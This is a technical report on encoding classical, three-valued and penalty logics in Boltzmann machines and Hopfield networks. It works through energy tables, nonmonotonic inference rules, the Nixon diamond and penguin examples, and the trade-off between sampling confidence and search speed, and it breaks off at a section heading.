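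| 1 1 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | false | false |
| 1 1 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | true | true |

Four valuations have energy −0.5 and four have energy 0. The conclusion is false only at 100 and 110, and both have energy 0, so transitivity passes.

The conclusion is true in six of the eight valuations, so an unfaithful encoding could pass the check by accident. The column for the premises guards against this by showing that the lowest-energy states are exactly the logical models. McArdle includes such a column in each of his tables.

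His network is slightly larger than it needs to be. The first two alternatives differ only in P, so the single alternative "Q and R" can replace them. The resulting network has two hidden units, and each valuation has the same lowest energy as it did in the original network.

McArdle built this network from the two premises joined together. He expected that adding the separate energy functions of the two conditionals would work too, but he left the question for further analysis. The clause-by-clause encoding that Tran and colleagues describe settles it, since a conditional between two letters is a clause. In this case the first conditional has the alternatives "not P" and "P and Q", the second has "not Q" and "Q and R", and the sum is

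E = −h<sub>1</sub>(−P + 0.5) − h<sub>2</sub>(P + Q − 1.5) − h<sub>3</sub>(−Q + 0.5) − h<sub>4</sub>(Q + R − 1.5)

The four logical models now have energy −1. The other four valuations have −0.5, since no valuation can break both conditionals, because breaking the first requires Q to be false and breaking the second requires Q to be true. The lowest states and the gap are the same as in the table. The sum works for any number of conditionals between plain letters, because making every letter true satisfies them all, so some valuation always reaches −Mε.

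### Disjunctive syllogism, resolution and refutation

For disjunctive syllogism, the premises "P or Q" and "not P" become two alternatives, "P and not P" and "Q and not P". The first is a contradiction. The +1 from P and the −1 from "not P" cancel, so the first hidden unit has an input of −0.5 under every valuation and never switches on. The second hidden unit has a positive input only when P is false and Q is true. Only that valuation has energy −0.5, and the conclusion "Q" is true in it.

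McArdle's version of resolution uses four hidden units. With truth values written in the order P, Q, R, the premises "P or Q" and "not P or R" have their lowest energy at 010, 011, 101 and 111, and the conclusion "Q or R" is true in all four. McArdle works this out only for clauses of two letters and says that the argument extends to longer ones.

He also tests a modified form of resolution refutation, a procedure that logic programs use. The usual form shows that premises entail Q by adding "not Q" to them and applying resolution until it produces the empty clause, which has no literals and cannot be true. McArdle instead adds Q itself and minimises the energy. His example has the premises "P" and "if P then Q". With the query "Q", only the valuation with both letters true reaches an energy of −0.5. With the query "not Q", every valuation stays at 0. He concludes that minimising the energy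 singles out no valuation if the query contradicts the premises, and otherwise singles out valuations that make the query true.

That is correct, but the altered test shows whether a query is compatible with the premises, whereas refutation is supposed to show whether it follows from them. Given only the premise "P or Q", the queries "P" and "not P" each have a valuation at −0.5, yet neither follows. A test for entailment still has to assume the negation of the proposed conclusion. McArdle's inconsistent example happens to do this for Q. Adding "not Q" to the premises "P" and "if P then Q" leaves every valuation at 0, which shows that those premises entail Q.

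The encoding theorem guarantees these results for classical logic. The lowest-energy states are the logical models of any consistent premises, so the conclusion of any sound rule is true in every such state. This also holds for long clauses and rules that the thesis doesn't test. The tables illustrate the theorem for two or three letters, with weights set by hand. They don't show how training would change those weights or how often a sampling machine would visit the wrong states. They are still useful for finding errors in small formulas, and such a check would have revealed the misprint in the energy function in the two publications on Logical Boltzmann Machines.

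### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, a contradiction entails everything, a principle called explosion or *ex falso quodlibet*. No valuation makes "P and not P" true, so no valuation can be a counterexample to an inference from it. We can also derive any statement Q from the contradiction in two steps. "P" gives "P or Q", and disjunctive syllogism with "not P" then gives "Q".

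To test it, McArdle encodes "P and not P" together with an unrelated premise, R, and the tautology "Q or not Q", which says nothing but gives Q a unit in the network. After P cancels out, the energy function is

E = −h<sub>1</sub>(R + Q − 2.5) − h<sub>2</sub>(R − Q − 1.5)

Neither bracket can exceed −0.5, so both hidden units stay off and every valuation has energy 0. All valuations tie for the lowest energy, even though none satisfies all the premises.

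Whether explosion holds here depends on how one defines a consequence of the network. Under one definition, a conclusion follows if it is true in all the lowest-energy states. Since every valuation is now a lowest-energy state, only tautologies follow. Q does not follow, so explosion fails. But R does not follow either, although it was a premise unrelated to the contradiction.

The other definition uses only states whose energy reaches −ε, the value the encoding gives to logical models. When the premises are inconsistent, no state reaches −ε, so no conclusion has a counterexample and every conclusion follows, as in classical logic. When the premises are consistent, −ε is the lowest energy, so the two definitions agree.

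McArdle says both that explosion holds vacuously and that it does not explicitly hold, and his summary table marks it as holding in a "degenerate but philosophically similar sense". The second definition seems better for anyone who wants classical entailment. It does require the user to check the energy as well as the state, because a network at rest in a lowest state gives no other sign that its premises conflict. (Premises encoded separately and then added up behave differently under conflict, since the true ones still lower the energy.)

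McArdle also suggests that the network may handle contradictions better than classical logic does. A unit must be on or off, so it cannot represent P as both true and false, and he conjectures that at best it would oscillate and keep the machine from settling. In his energy function, however, the cancellation leaves P's unit with no connections, so its behaviour would not reveal the contradiction. The unit would never change under a deterministic rule that lets tied units keep their state, and under Gibbs sampling it would be on half the time, like the unit of any letter that no premise mentions.

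### Neither true nor false

In the rest of the thesis, McArdle adds a third truth value to try to handle contradictions better. The tables matter more for this report because McArdle omits the proofs and offers the tables as evidence that the encodings work.

His first extension is K3, a logic due to the mathematician Stephen Kleene, in which a statement can be True, False or Neither. Negation swaps True and False and leaves Neither unchanged. If the values are ranked False, Neither, True from lowest to highest, "and" takes the lower of its two values and "or" takes the higher. "If P then Q" still means "not P, or Q". A premise is satisfied only when it is True.

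For K3, McArdle keeps the classical SDNF and changes only the energy function, so that a letter counts as 1 if it is True and 0 if it is False or Neither. He reports that transitivity, disjunctive syllogism and resolution all hold, and that a contradiction again gives every valuation an energy of 0.

K3 obeys these rules, but the encoding is not faithful to K3 because it treats Neither like False. This is correct for a plain letter, which only True satisfies, but not for a negated letter. When P is Neither, "not P" is also Neither and should not count as satisfied, but the energy function treats it as satisfied because P contributes 0.

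The error shows in the transitivity table, where 15 of the 27 valuations have the lowest energy, but eight of those 15 are not logical models of the premises under K3's truth tables. In one of the eight, P is Neither and Q and R are False. Both "if P then Q" and the conclusion "if P then R" are then Neither, yet the energy is −0.5. In four of the eight, the conclusion is not true, so transitivity fails the test that McArdle set. His table marks the premises and the conclusion as satisfied in all of them. Working out those columns from K3's truth tables would have exposed the problem. The disjunctive syllogism table also has one lowest-energy state that is not a logical model, and the resolution table has two, but the conclusion happens to be true in all three.

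If Neither counted against negated letters, the eight false logical models would disappear, but so would two of the seven real ones. For example, when P is Neither and Q and R are True, both conditionals are True, but every alternative in the classical SDNF contains P or "not P", so none of them is True. So the rewriting into SDNF itself has to change in a three-valued logic.

### Both true and false

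McArdle does change it for his second extension, the Logic of Paradox (LP). The philosopher Graham Priest, who holds that some contradictions are true, created LP. It has the same truth tables as K3, but its third value means Both and counts as satisfying a premise. A statement and its negation can therefore both hold without every other statement following from them.

The classical SDNF of "P or Q" has the alternatives "P" and "not P, and Q". These are not mutually exclusive in LP. If P is Both, then "not P" is also Both, so both alternatives are satisfied when Q is True. To express that P is not satisfied at all, McArdle adds two connectives to the language. One is True when a statement is True or Both, and the other is True only when the statement is True. Otherwise, each is False. The second alternative can then require P to be strictly False.

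He conjectures that LP cannot express "P is not satisfied" without such additions, and invites others to disprove it. The conjecture is true. If every letter has the value Both, the truth tables give every formula of LP the value Both, so every formula is satisfied. But a formula that meant "P is not satisfied" would have to be unsatisfied in that case.

The LP energy function uses one threshold for "True or Both" and another for "True", so the model is not strictly an ordinary RBM, whose binary units enter the energy directly. One could make it an ordinary RBM by giving each letter two binary units, one for each threshold, and excluding the combination in which only the "True" unit is on.

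The tables support the encoding here. The transitivity premises have 21 logical models among the 27 valuations, and these are exactly the valuations with energy −0.5. One of them makes P True, Q Both and R False. "If P then Q" and "if Q then R" are satisfied because each contains Q, which is Both, but "if P then R" is False, so transitivity fails, as it should in LP. Disjunctive syllogism fails when P is Both and Q is False, because P being Both satisfies both "P or Q" and "not P".

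Explosion fails here too, but this time the states do not all tie for the lowest energy. McArdle encodes the same contradictory premises as before. In every lowest-energy state, P is Both and R is satisfied, while Q can have any of the three values. The unrelated premise R therefore still holds, and nothing follows about Q.

This is a serious drawback, because LP gives up these rules even when the premises are consistent. "P or Q" and "not P" have a consistent model, yet a valuation that assigns Both to P still blocks the inference to Q.

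### Restoring the rules with a penalty

Priest's remedy was another logic, minimally inconsistent LP, which considers only the logical models that are as consistent as the premises allow. It allows every inference that LP allows and none that is invalid in classical logic, according to a review of Priest's paper *Minimally inconsistent LP* (1992).

McArdle implements this by adding a penalty to the energy. If k of the n letters have the value Both, the penalty is

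kε / (n + 1)

With ε = 0.5, each such letter adds a penalty of 0.125 in a formula with three letters and about 0.167 in one with two. The total penalty is always less than ε, so every logical model of LP still has negative energy and every other valuation stays at 0 or above. One energy function can therefore serve both logics. The states with negative energy give the consequences of LP, and the lowest-energy states give those of the minimally inconsistent version.

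The next table shows how the penalty affects the counterexamples to each rule. The premises for explosion are "P", "not P" and "R", and the proposed conclusion is "Q".

| Rule | Counterexample in LP | Energy without penalty | Energy with penalty | Lowest energy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | P True, Q Both, R False | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Disjunctive syllogism | P Both, Q False | −0.5 | −0.333 | −0.5 |
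| Resolution | P Both, Q False, R False | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Explosion | P Both, Q False, R True | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

For the first three rules, the counterexample is no longer a lowest-energy state. Only the classical models remain at −0.5, so the conclusions follow again. For explosion, no consistent valuation satisfies the premises. The counterexample is still among the lowest-energy states, and Q does not follow.

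The penalty also makes contradictory queries more informative. In the classical network, adding "not Q" to the premises "P" and "if P then Q" left every valuation tied at an energy of 0. With the penalty, two valuations share the lowest energy, about −0.333. P is Both and Q is False in one, while P is True and Q is Both in the other. This places the conflict in one of the two letters but doesn't determine which.

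McArdle's penalty counts inconsistent letters, while Priest's definition compares two logical models by whether the inconsistent letters of one are a proper subset of the other's. This difference can change which conclusions follow from a premise. One example is the premise "either P is both true and false, or Q and R both are". Under Priest's definition, making only P inconsistent and making only Q and R inconsistent are both minimal, since neither set of letters contains the other. McArdle's penalty gives the first an energy of −0.375 and the second −0.25, so only the first is a lowest state. "P and not P" therefore follows from the premise in his network, but not in Priest's logic. None of the examples in the thesis shows this difference.

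### Rules that hold by default

The rules that this logic recovers are weaker than the classical versions, because a new premise can cancel a conclusion. *On Priest on nonmonotonic and inductive logic* (Restall, 2016) explains this with disjunctive syllogism. "P or Q" and "not P" have a consistent logical model, so the logic ignores valuations in which P is Both, and Q follows. Adding the premise "P and not P" forces P to be Both. A valuation with Q False is then no more inconsistent than one with Q True, so Q no longer follows.

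McArdle's penalty gives the same result. Without the extra premise, the only lowest-energy state has P False and Q True, at −0.5. With it, two states tie for lowest at about −0.333. P is Both in each, while Q is True in one and False in the other. Logicians call a logic nonmonotonic if adding premises can remove conclusions, as it does here. Classical logic, K3 and LP are all monotonic.

Priest has argued that any nonmonotonic logic may lead from truth to untruth, as when someone infers that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. Restall disagrees, arguing that if contradictions are never true, the real situation always corresponds to a fully consistent valuation. Whenever the premises are true, this valuation is one of their minimal logical models, so any conclusion the logic permits is also true. For someone who rejects true contradictions, disjunctive syllogism is therefore as safe in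 Priest's logic as in classical logic when the premises are true. A reasoner has to withdraw the conclusion Q only if the premises contradict each other, in which case at least one of them must be false.

Because conclusions can be withdrawn, a system built on McArdle's penalty could not safely store a conclusion and later reason from it alone. It would have to minimise the energy again with all the original premises. For example, "(P and not P) or R" follows from "P and not P". That statement has consistent logical models, and R is true in all of them, so R follows when the statement is the only premise. Yet R does not follow from "P and not P". Conclusions therefore cannot be chained freely in this logic, even though the inference from "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" to "if P then R" is valid in it.

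## Weighted and conflicting premises

When premises conflict, the lowest-energy states of the clause-by-clause encoding are those that break the fewest clauses. Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, built a logic called penalty logic on this behaviour. Each premise has a positive number as its penalty. A valuation's total penalty is the sum of the penalties of the premises it makes false, and a conclusion follows if it is true in every valuation with the lowest total. Pinkas intended the system for rules with exceptions and for information from unreliable sources. He published a fuller account in 1995.

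### What a broken premise costs

The weighted energy function multiplies each clause's product from the unweighted encoding by the clause's penalty and adds the results, so the energy equals the total penalty of the violated clauses. *Neural Networks, Penalty Logic and Optimality Theory* (Blutner, 2009) gives a translation for premises of any form, in which "not" turns a value v into 1 − v and "and" multiplies two values.

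Take the premises "P", "not P" and "R", each with penalty 1. The energy is

E = (1 − P) + P + (1 − R) = 2 − R

The total penalty does not depend on P. It is 1 when R is true and 2 when R is false, so R follows. P and any unrelated letter Q are each true in some of the lowest-penalty valuations and false in others, so the contradiction does not entail everything. McArdle's network failed to derive R because he joined the premises into one formula before encoding them.

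The grouping of premises therefore matters, unlike in classical logic. If "P and R" is one premise and "not P" another, each with penalty 1, three valuations tie with a total penalty of 1. P and R are both false in one of them, so R no longer follows. Repeating a premise also matters, though it makes no difference in classical logic. If "P" is listed twice, violating it carries a total penalty of 2, compared with 1 for "not P", so P follows.

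One can also find the conclusions without using energies, by dropping enough premises to remove the conflict, choosing those with the smallest total penalty, and checking what the remaining premises entail. In the example, either "P" or "not P" must be dropped, and R remains in both cases. If several choices tie, a conclusion must follow from each. According to Blutner, Pinkas proved that this method always gives the same conclusions as the one based on lowest-energy valuations.

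### The Nixon diamond

A standard puzzle about conflicting rules concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. Tran and d'Avila Garcez encode it in an RBM with these penalties:

- If Nixon, then Republican: 1000
- If Nixon, then Quaker: 1000
- If Republican, then not pacifist: 10
- If Quaker, then pacifist: 10

Here "Nixon" means that the person under discussion is Nixon. Clamping it at 1 leaves eight valuations, and the next table shows the four with the lowest energy.

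| Republican | Quaker | Pacifist | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1000 |

Given "Nixon", "Republican" and "Quaker" follow, but neither "pacifist" nor its negation does. In classical logic, the four rules entail that the person is not Nixon, so adding "Nixon" as a premise produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

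The tie depends on the two weak rules having equal penalties. If the rule about Quakers had a penalty of 11, Nixon would be a pacifist in the single valuation with the lowest total penalty. A penalty of 900 would lead to the same conclusion, so the conclusion alone doesn't show how close the decision was.

Penalties also add up, so several weak premises can outweigh a strong one. Blutner encodes a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with a penalty of 5 for injuring a human and 2 for disobeying an order. If someone orders the robot to kill, refusing incurs a penalty of 2 and obeying a penalty of 5, so the robot should refuse. But if there were three such orders, each with its own penalty of 2 and each requiring the same killing, refusing them all would incur a total penalty of 6, while obeying would still incur 5. Asimov's laws would still forbid obeying, because an order never overrides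 the ban on injury. To encode a strict priority, a penalty must be larger than the sum of all the lower-priority penalties.

### Reading premises off the weights

The translation also works in reverse. In Blutner's version, a positive connection between A and B becomes the premise "A and B", a negative connection becomes "not both A and B", and the size of the weight becomes the penalty. A bias becomes a premise about a single letter.

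As a result, every Hopfield network is equivalent to some set of weighted premises. D'Avila Garcez and Odense contrast this with encodings that hold only for particular weights. Training can change the premises and their penalties, but the network can still be expressed in penalty logic. This is a weak guarantee, because the new premises may be false or useless.

Different sets of premises can correspond to the same network. For example, the two-unit network for "if A then B" has energy A − AB, which the reverse translation turns into "not A" and "A and B", each with penalty 1. These two premises contradict each other, yet each valuation's total penalty is exactly its network energy plus 1, and the valuations with the lowest total penalty are the three logical models of the conditional. One therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether the intended premises conflict, without also knowing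 what energy a valuation would have if it satisfied all of those premises.

### Birds, penguins and transitivity

Let "A leads to B" mean that B is true in every valuation that has the lowest energy when A is clamped at 1. This conditional depends on the network's whole energy function, whereas the formula "if A then B" is true or false in a single valuation.

Consider three premises: "if penguin then bird" with penalty 1000, "if bird then flies" with penalty 10, and "if penguin then not flies" with penalty 20.

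| Penguin | Bird | Flies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1020 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

With "bird" clamped, the valuation with the lowest penalty describes a flying bird that is not a penguin, and its penalty is 0. With "penguin" clamped, it describes a flightless bird, and its penalty is 10. Transitivity therefore fails, because "penguin" leads to "bird" and "bird" leads to "flies", but "penguin" leads to "not flies".

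Two other classical rules fail in the same network. Under monotonicity, adding information never removes a conclusion, but here "bird" leads to "flies" while "bird and penguin" does not. Contraposition would turn "bird leads to not penguin" into "penguin leads to not bird", which is false here.

No adjustment of the penalties could keep transitivity and still allow exceptions. "Bird and penguin" trivially leads to "bird". If "bird" leads to "flies", transitivity would make "bird and penguin" lead to "flies" as well.

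The conclusion that the penguin doesn't fly depends on the penalties: 20 for the rule that penguins don't fly and 10 for the rule that birds fly. If the penguin rule had a penalty of 5, "penguin" would lead to "flies". Penalty logic has no built-in preference for the more specific rule, so whoever sets the penalties has to build that preference into them.

### The rules that survive

In 1990, Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor identified a set of rules that conditionals with exceptions could reasonably keep. Logicians call a conditional that obeys these rules preferential. In 1992, Lehmann and Magidor added another rule, rational monotonicity, to define rational conditionals. The next table compares the main rules with the classical ones that fail for conditionals with exceptions.

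| Rule | From | Infer | Cheapest valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | A leads to B; "A and B" leads to C | A leads to C | holds |
| Cautious monotonicity | A leads to B; A leads to C | "A and B" leads to C | holds |
| Or | A leads to C; B leads to C | "A or B" leads to C | holds |
| Rational monotonicity | A leads to C; A does not lead to "not B" | "A and B" leads to C | holds |
| Transitivity | A leads to B; B leads to C | A leads to C | fails |
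| Monotonicity | A leads to C | "A and B" leads to C | fails |
| Contraposition | A leads to B | "not B" leads to "not A" | fails |

The proofs for the surviving rules are short. If B is true in all the cheapest valuations for A, these are also the cheapest valuations for "A and B". The two therefore lead to the same conclusions, which gives both cut and cautious monotonicity. For the "or" rule, any cheapest valuation for "A or B" makes at least one of the two true, and it must be among the cheapest for that one. (Clamping "A or B" means considering only valuations that make it true, since no single unit stands for it.)

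Rational monotonicity holds because penalties are numbers, so any two valuations can be compared. If B is true in at least one of the lowest-penalty valuations for A, then the lowest-penalty valuations for "A and B" are exactly those in which B is true. Every conclusion that follows from A therefore also follows from "A and B".

Cut and cautious monotonicity mean that once A has led to B, one can clamp B as well without gaining or losing any conclusions, provided that A stays clamped. In the penguin network, one can safely clamp "bird" along with "penguin", but not in place of it.

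### When "not A" arrives later

Disjunctive syllogism holds among conclusions the network gives at the same time. If "A or B" and "not A" are both true in all the lowest-energy valuations, B is true in all of them too. The rule can fail when "not A" is added later.

Suppose that the only premise is "A", with penalty 1, and that the unit for B has no connections. With nothing clamped, A is true in every lowest-penalty valuation, so "A or B" is too. Clamping A at 0 leaves two valuations, both with penalty 1, and B is true in only one of them. B therefore does not follow, even though "A or B" followed before A was clamped.

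A sensible person would reason the same way. Someone who believes the keys are in the coat can infer that the keys are in the coat or the car. If the coat turns out to be empty, that inference gives no reason to look in the car.

By rational monotonicity, the later step is safe if A is false in at least one of the lowest-energy valuations at the start. Clamping A at 0 then keeps some of those valuations. "A or B" is still true in them, so B follows.

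Adding "A or B" as a separate premise also helps, but only if its penalty is large enough. If "A" has penalty 1, "not B" penalty 3 and "A or B" penalty 5, then with A clamped at 0 the total penalty is 4 when B is true and 6 when B is false, so B follows. If the penalty on "A or B" were 2, the total with B false would be only 3, and "not B" would follow.

### Premises that nothing can outweigh

One can protect a group of premises completely by giving each a penalty greater than S, the total of all penalties outside the group. If the protected premises are consistent with the clamped facts, some valuation satisfies them all with a total penalty of at most S, while any valuation that violates one has a penalty greater than S. Every lowest-penalty valuation therefore satisfies the whole group, and everything that the group and the clamped facts classically entail also follows in the network.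 Transitivity, disjunctive syllogism and resolution all hold for protected premises.

In the Nixon diamond, the two rules with penalty 1000 are protected, since the other penalties total only 20. In the penguin network, "if penguin then bird" is protected, since the other penalties total 30. A chain of conditionals is safe only if every conditional in it is protected, and "if bird then flies" is not.

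Clamping a premise has the same effect as giving it an unlimited penalty, because it excludes every valuation that makes the premise false. But clamping all three penguin premises would force the classical conclusion that there are no penguins, since a penguin would have to fly, because it is a bird, and also not fly.

If the clamped facts contradict the protected premises, at least one protected premise must be violated, and the lowest total penalty rises above S. A user who knows S and the true minimum can detect the contradiction.

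### What settling does to the rules

These results all assume that the network finds its lowest-energy valuations. In *Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (1991) instead define inference by the state a network settles into. They clamp the input units on, let the activity stabilise, and count a pattern as a conclusion if it is active in the final state. They treat an inactive unit as a lack of positive information rather than as falsity.

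Under this definition, an input always leads to itself, and two separate conclusions can always be combined. Cut and cautious monotonicity seemed to hold in almost every network they considered, but they found a counterexample with four units. Its connections are as follows:

- units 1 and 2: 1
- units 1 and 4: 2
- units 3 and 4: 3
- units 2 and 3: −10

If the input is unit 1, units 2 and 4 switch on. Unit 2 then inhibits unit 3 too strongly for unit 4 to activate it. If the input is unit 4, units 1 and 3 switch on, and unit 3 inhibits unit 2. Each input activates the other, so cut and cautious monotonicity together require them to have the same conclusions, but unit 2 switches on only when the input is unit 1, and unit 3 only when it is unit 4.

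The failure occurs because settling from unit 1 stops in a local minimum. With binary units and no biases, the final state reached from unit 1 has energy −3, and the one reached from unit 4 has energy −5. The second state is available from either input and is the global minimum for both, so the search breaks the rules even though the energy function supports them. Blutner obtains both rules for symmetric networks by defining inference in terms of global minima.

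Balkenius and Gärdenfors also simulated networks in which the effect of an input shrinks as a unit nears the limit of its activity, so that no input can completely block an opposing one. They found no violations in these networks, but they didn't prove that none exist.

Transitivity and the "or" rule both fail under Balkenius and Gärdenfors's definition. In their counterexample to the "or" rule, units 1 and 3 each excite unit 4, and unit 2 inhibits it more weakly. The pattern of units 1 and 2 activates unit 4, and so does the pattern of units 2 and 3. Balkenius and Gärdenfors define the "or" of two patterns as the part they share, here unit 2 alone, which only inhibits unit 4. The example therefore doesn't contradict the proof for lowest-penalty valuations, where "or" means that at least one of the patterns is present.

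### Exact matches between networks and logics

Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* proves much stronger results for a simpler kind of network, the inhibition net, which has no weights. Some connections pass activity from one node to another, and others let a node block such a connection. If the net has no loops, each input leads to exactly one stable state.

Leitgeb represents a statement by a set of nodes and counts the statement as believed when all of them are active. In one example, node 1 represents "bird" and activates nodes 2 and 3. Nodes 1 and 2 together represent "flies", nodes 1 and 3 represent "has wings", and nodes 1 and 4 represent "penguin". Node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. The input "bird" therefore leads to "flies" and "has wings", while the input "penguin" leads to "has wings" and "not flies".

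Leitgeb identifies an exactly matching class of nets for each of five systems of rules from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. The conditionals of every net in the class obey the system's rules (soundness), and every consistent set of conditionals closed under those rules is the full set of conditionals for some net in the class (completeness). The preferential rules are one of the five systems. Two others include monotonicity or contraposition, and their nets have no blocking connections.

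The "or" rule also requires that, among the nodes that carry meaning, adding input nodes never switches other nodes on, though it may switch them off. Leitgeb calls the bird example preferential, but it violates this condition because adding node 1 switches on node 2. It also breaks the "or" rule itself. Both "bird" and "not bird" lead to the formula "if bird then flies", which corresponds to node 2 alone, but "bird or not bird" corresponds to no input, which leaves node 2 off. This error in the example doesn't affect the theorem.

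Inhibition nets have one-way connections and no energy function, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Hopfield networks or RBMs. These networks can instead be matched to rational conditionals. Lehmann and Magidor showed that these are the conditionals that come from ranking valuations by how normal they are. With finitely many letters, penalty logic can reproduce any such ranking by adding, for each valuation, a premise that only that valuation violates, with a penalty equal to its rank. Energy functions can therefore produce every rational conditional in which only contradictions lead to contradictions. They can't produce a preferential conditional that violates rational monotonicity, at least when each letter has its own unit.

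### Two standards for the same behaviour

These failures are defects for anyone who wants classical deduction. In a theorem prover, a new premise must not invalidate a proven lemma, and a safety constraint is of little use if enough minor preferences can outweigh it. Such a user has to keep the premises from being outweighed and check that the clamped facts don't contradict them.

The same behaviour makes the network useful for modelling rules with exceptions. People who say that birds fly don't mean to deny that penguins exist, and people who hear of a Quaker Republican don't infer unrelated claims from the conflicting generalisations about Quakers and Republicans. *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models*, by Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, uses a preferential logic of this kind to describe trained networks from their inputs and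 outputs.

The two standards disagree only when there is a conflict. If the premises and the clamped facts can all be true together, the lowest total penalty is 0 and the valuations that reach it are exactly their logical models, so the conclusions are the classical ones whatever the individual penalties. Clamping "bird" gives "flies" with a total penalty of 0, as in classical logic. Clamping "penguin" gives "not flies" with a total penalty of 10. A classical reasoner should then report an inconsistency, while someone using "birds fly" as a rule of thumb can accept the answer.

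## Finding the minimum: search, temperature and proof

A faithful encoding gives the right valuations the lowest energy, but the network still has to find them. It visits one state at a time and may take very long to reach one with the lowest energy. Even then, a single state is rarely enough to establish a conclusion.

### One logical model or all of them

Suppose McArdle's network for "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" settles with P, Q and R all true, at energy −0.5. This proves that the premises can be true together, but not that R follows from them, because the valuation with all three false has the same energy.

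One can prove an entailment by checking that the conclusion holds in every logical model, or by clamping the conclusion's negation and showing that no state reaches the target energy, which is −0.5 here. The negation of "if P then R" has P on and R off. The energy is then 0 whether Q is on or off, so neither state reaches the target and the conclusion follows.

Complexity theory puts these tasks in different classes. Deciding whether a formula has a logical model is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, here the logical model itself. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Deciding whether premises entail a conclusion is coNP-complete. coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate, here a counterexample. Nobody knows of a kind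 of short certificate that covers every "yes" to an entailment question.

Most researchers believe that no method is fast on all formulas for either task. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that the underlying question, P versus NP, was still open on 25 November 2026. But this question concerns the worst case, and many large formulas are easy in practice.

Some networks are also easy to minimize. In his thesis, Pinkas gave a distributed algorithm that efficiently finds a global minimum for certain network layouts, and proved negative results for less restricted ones. A chain of conditionals shows how a layout can help. Each link "if A then B" has the energy A − AB, and we clamp the first letter on and the last one off. Working along the chain, we record the lowest total energy so far with each letter on, and the lowest with it off. These two values are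 0 and 1 for the second letter and for every letter after it. With the last letter off, the total energy is therefore at least 1, so no state reaches 0. This proves transitivity for a chain of any length, with work proportional to its length.

When premises conflict, there is no target energy. The search has to find the lowest energy with Q on and the lowest with Q off, and Q follows only if the second is higher. A search that gets stuck overestimates the minimum, so if it gets stuck with Q off, Q can appear to follow when it doesn't.

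### How often noise breaks transitivity

A sampling RBM spends some of its time in states that break the premises. One can calculate how much from the free energy, which Tran and colleagues use to combine all the hidden settings of a valuation into one number:

F(x) = −Σ log(1 + e<sup>c × input to h<sub>j</sub></sup>)

Here the sum runs over the hidden units and c is the confidence value, so a higher c acts like a lower temperature. In the long run, the network visits each valuation with a probability proportional to e<sup>−F</sup>, which equals the product of 1 + e<sup>c × input</sup> over the hidden units.

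With P clamped at 1, the transitivity network has four valuations left. The inputs below come from McArdle's energy function with ε = 0.5.

| Q R | Inputs to h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub> | e<sup>−F</sup> at c = 5 | Probability at c = 5 | Probability at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 | 1.08 | 6.1% | 0.005% |
| 0 1 | −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 | 1.17 | 6.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 0 | −0.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 1.08 | 6.2% | 0.005% |
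| 1 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 14.27 | 81.0% | 99.99% |

R follows from P and the two conditionals, so it should always be on. At c = 5, it is on 87.7% of the time. In 6.7% of samples, R is on only by chance, because Q is off and the first conditional is false. At c = 20, R is on more than 99.99% of the time.

These percentages are not degrees of support for R. When P is clamped at 0, R is on about two thirds of the time, even though the premises don't determine whether R is true.

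| c | R on when P = 1 (R follows) | R on when P = 0 (R does not follow) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 66.7% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 66.7% |

At c = 1 the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. Raising c fixes the left column, but the right column stays near two thirds because R is true in two of the three logical models that have P false. A user who reported every letter that was on in most samples would therefore wrongly report R at any confidence.

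A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. With ten unconstrained letters, the statement "at least one of them is true" holds in 1,023 of the 1,024 valuations, or 99.9%, but still doesn't follow. With thirty letters, a perfect sampler would need about a billion samples on average to find the one counterexample.

The 99.99% figure also depends on the network being very small. In an SDNF network, each logical model has a weight of about e<sup>cε</sup>, or roughly 22,000 at c = 20, while every other valuation has a weight of at least 1. If only one valuation in a billion were a logical model, the network would spend about 0.002% of its time in that model. The confidence needed to suppress errors therefore grows with the number of free letters.

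### What higher confidence costs

Higher confidence makes the network slower to move between logical models. Suppose nothing is clamped and the transitivity network starts with all its letters off. The hidden unit for "not P and not Q" is then on, and it holds P and Q off while R varies freely. The network usually reaches the other two logical models only after noise switches that unit off or switches on a competing one. This takes about a dozen rounds of Gibbs sampling on average at c = 5, and about 22,000 at c = 20. Raising c from 5 to 20 therefore cuts the error rate for R from 12% to 0.01% but makes this search nearly two thousand times slower.

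Tran and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they plotted the free energy of a small formula. A low c smoothed the landscape but narrowed the gap between the local minima and the global one, while a high c raised the barriers between good regions. The usual compromise is simulated annealing, which starts the search with a lot of noise and gradually reduces it. Pinkas described this in 1991 as trading time for correctness, since a longer search is more likely to give a correct answer.

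### Collecting every logical model

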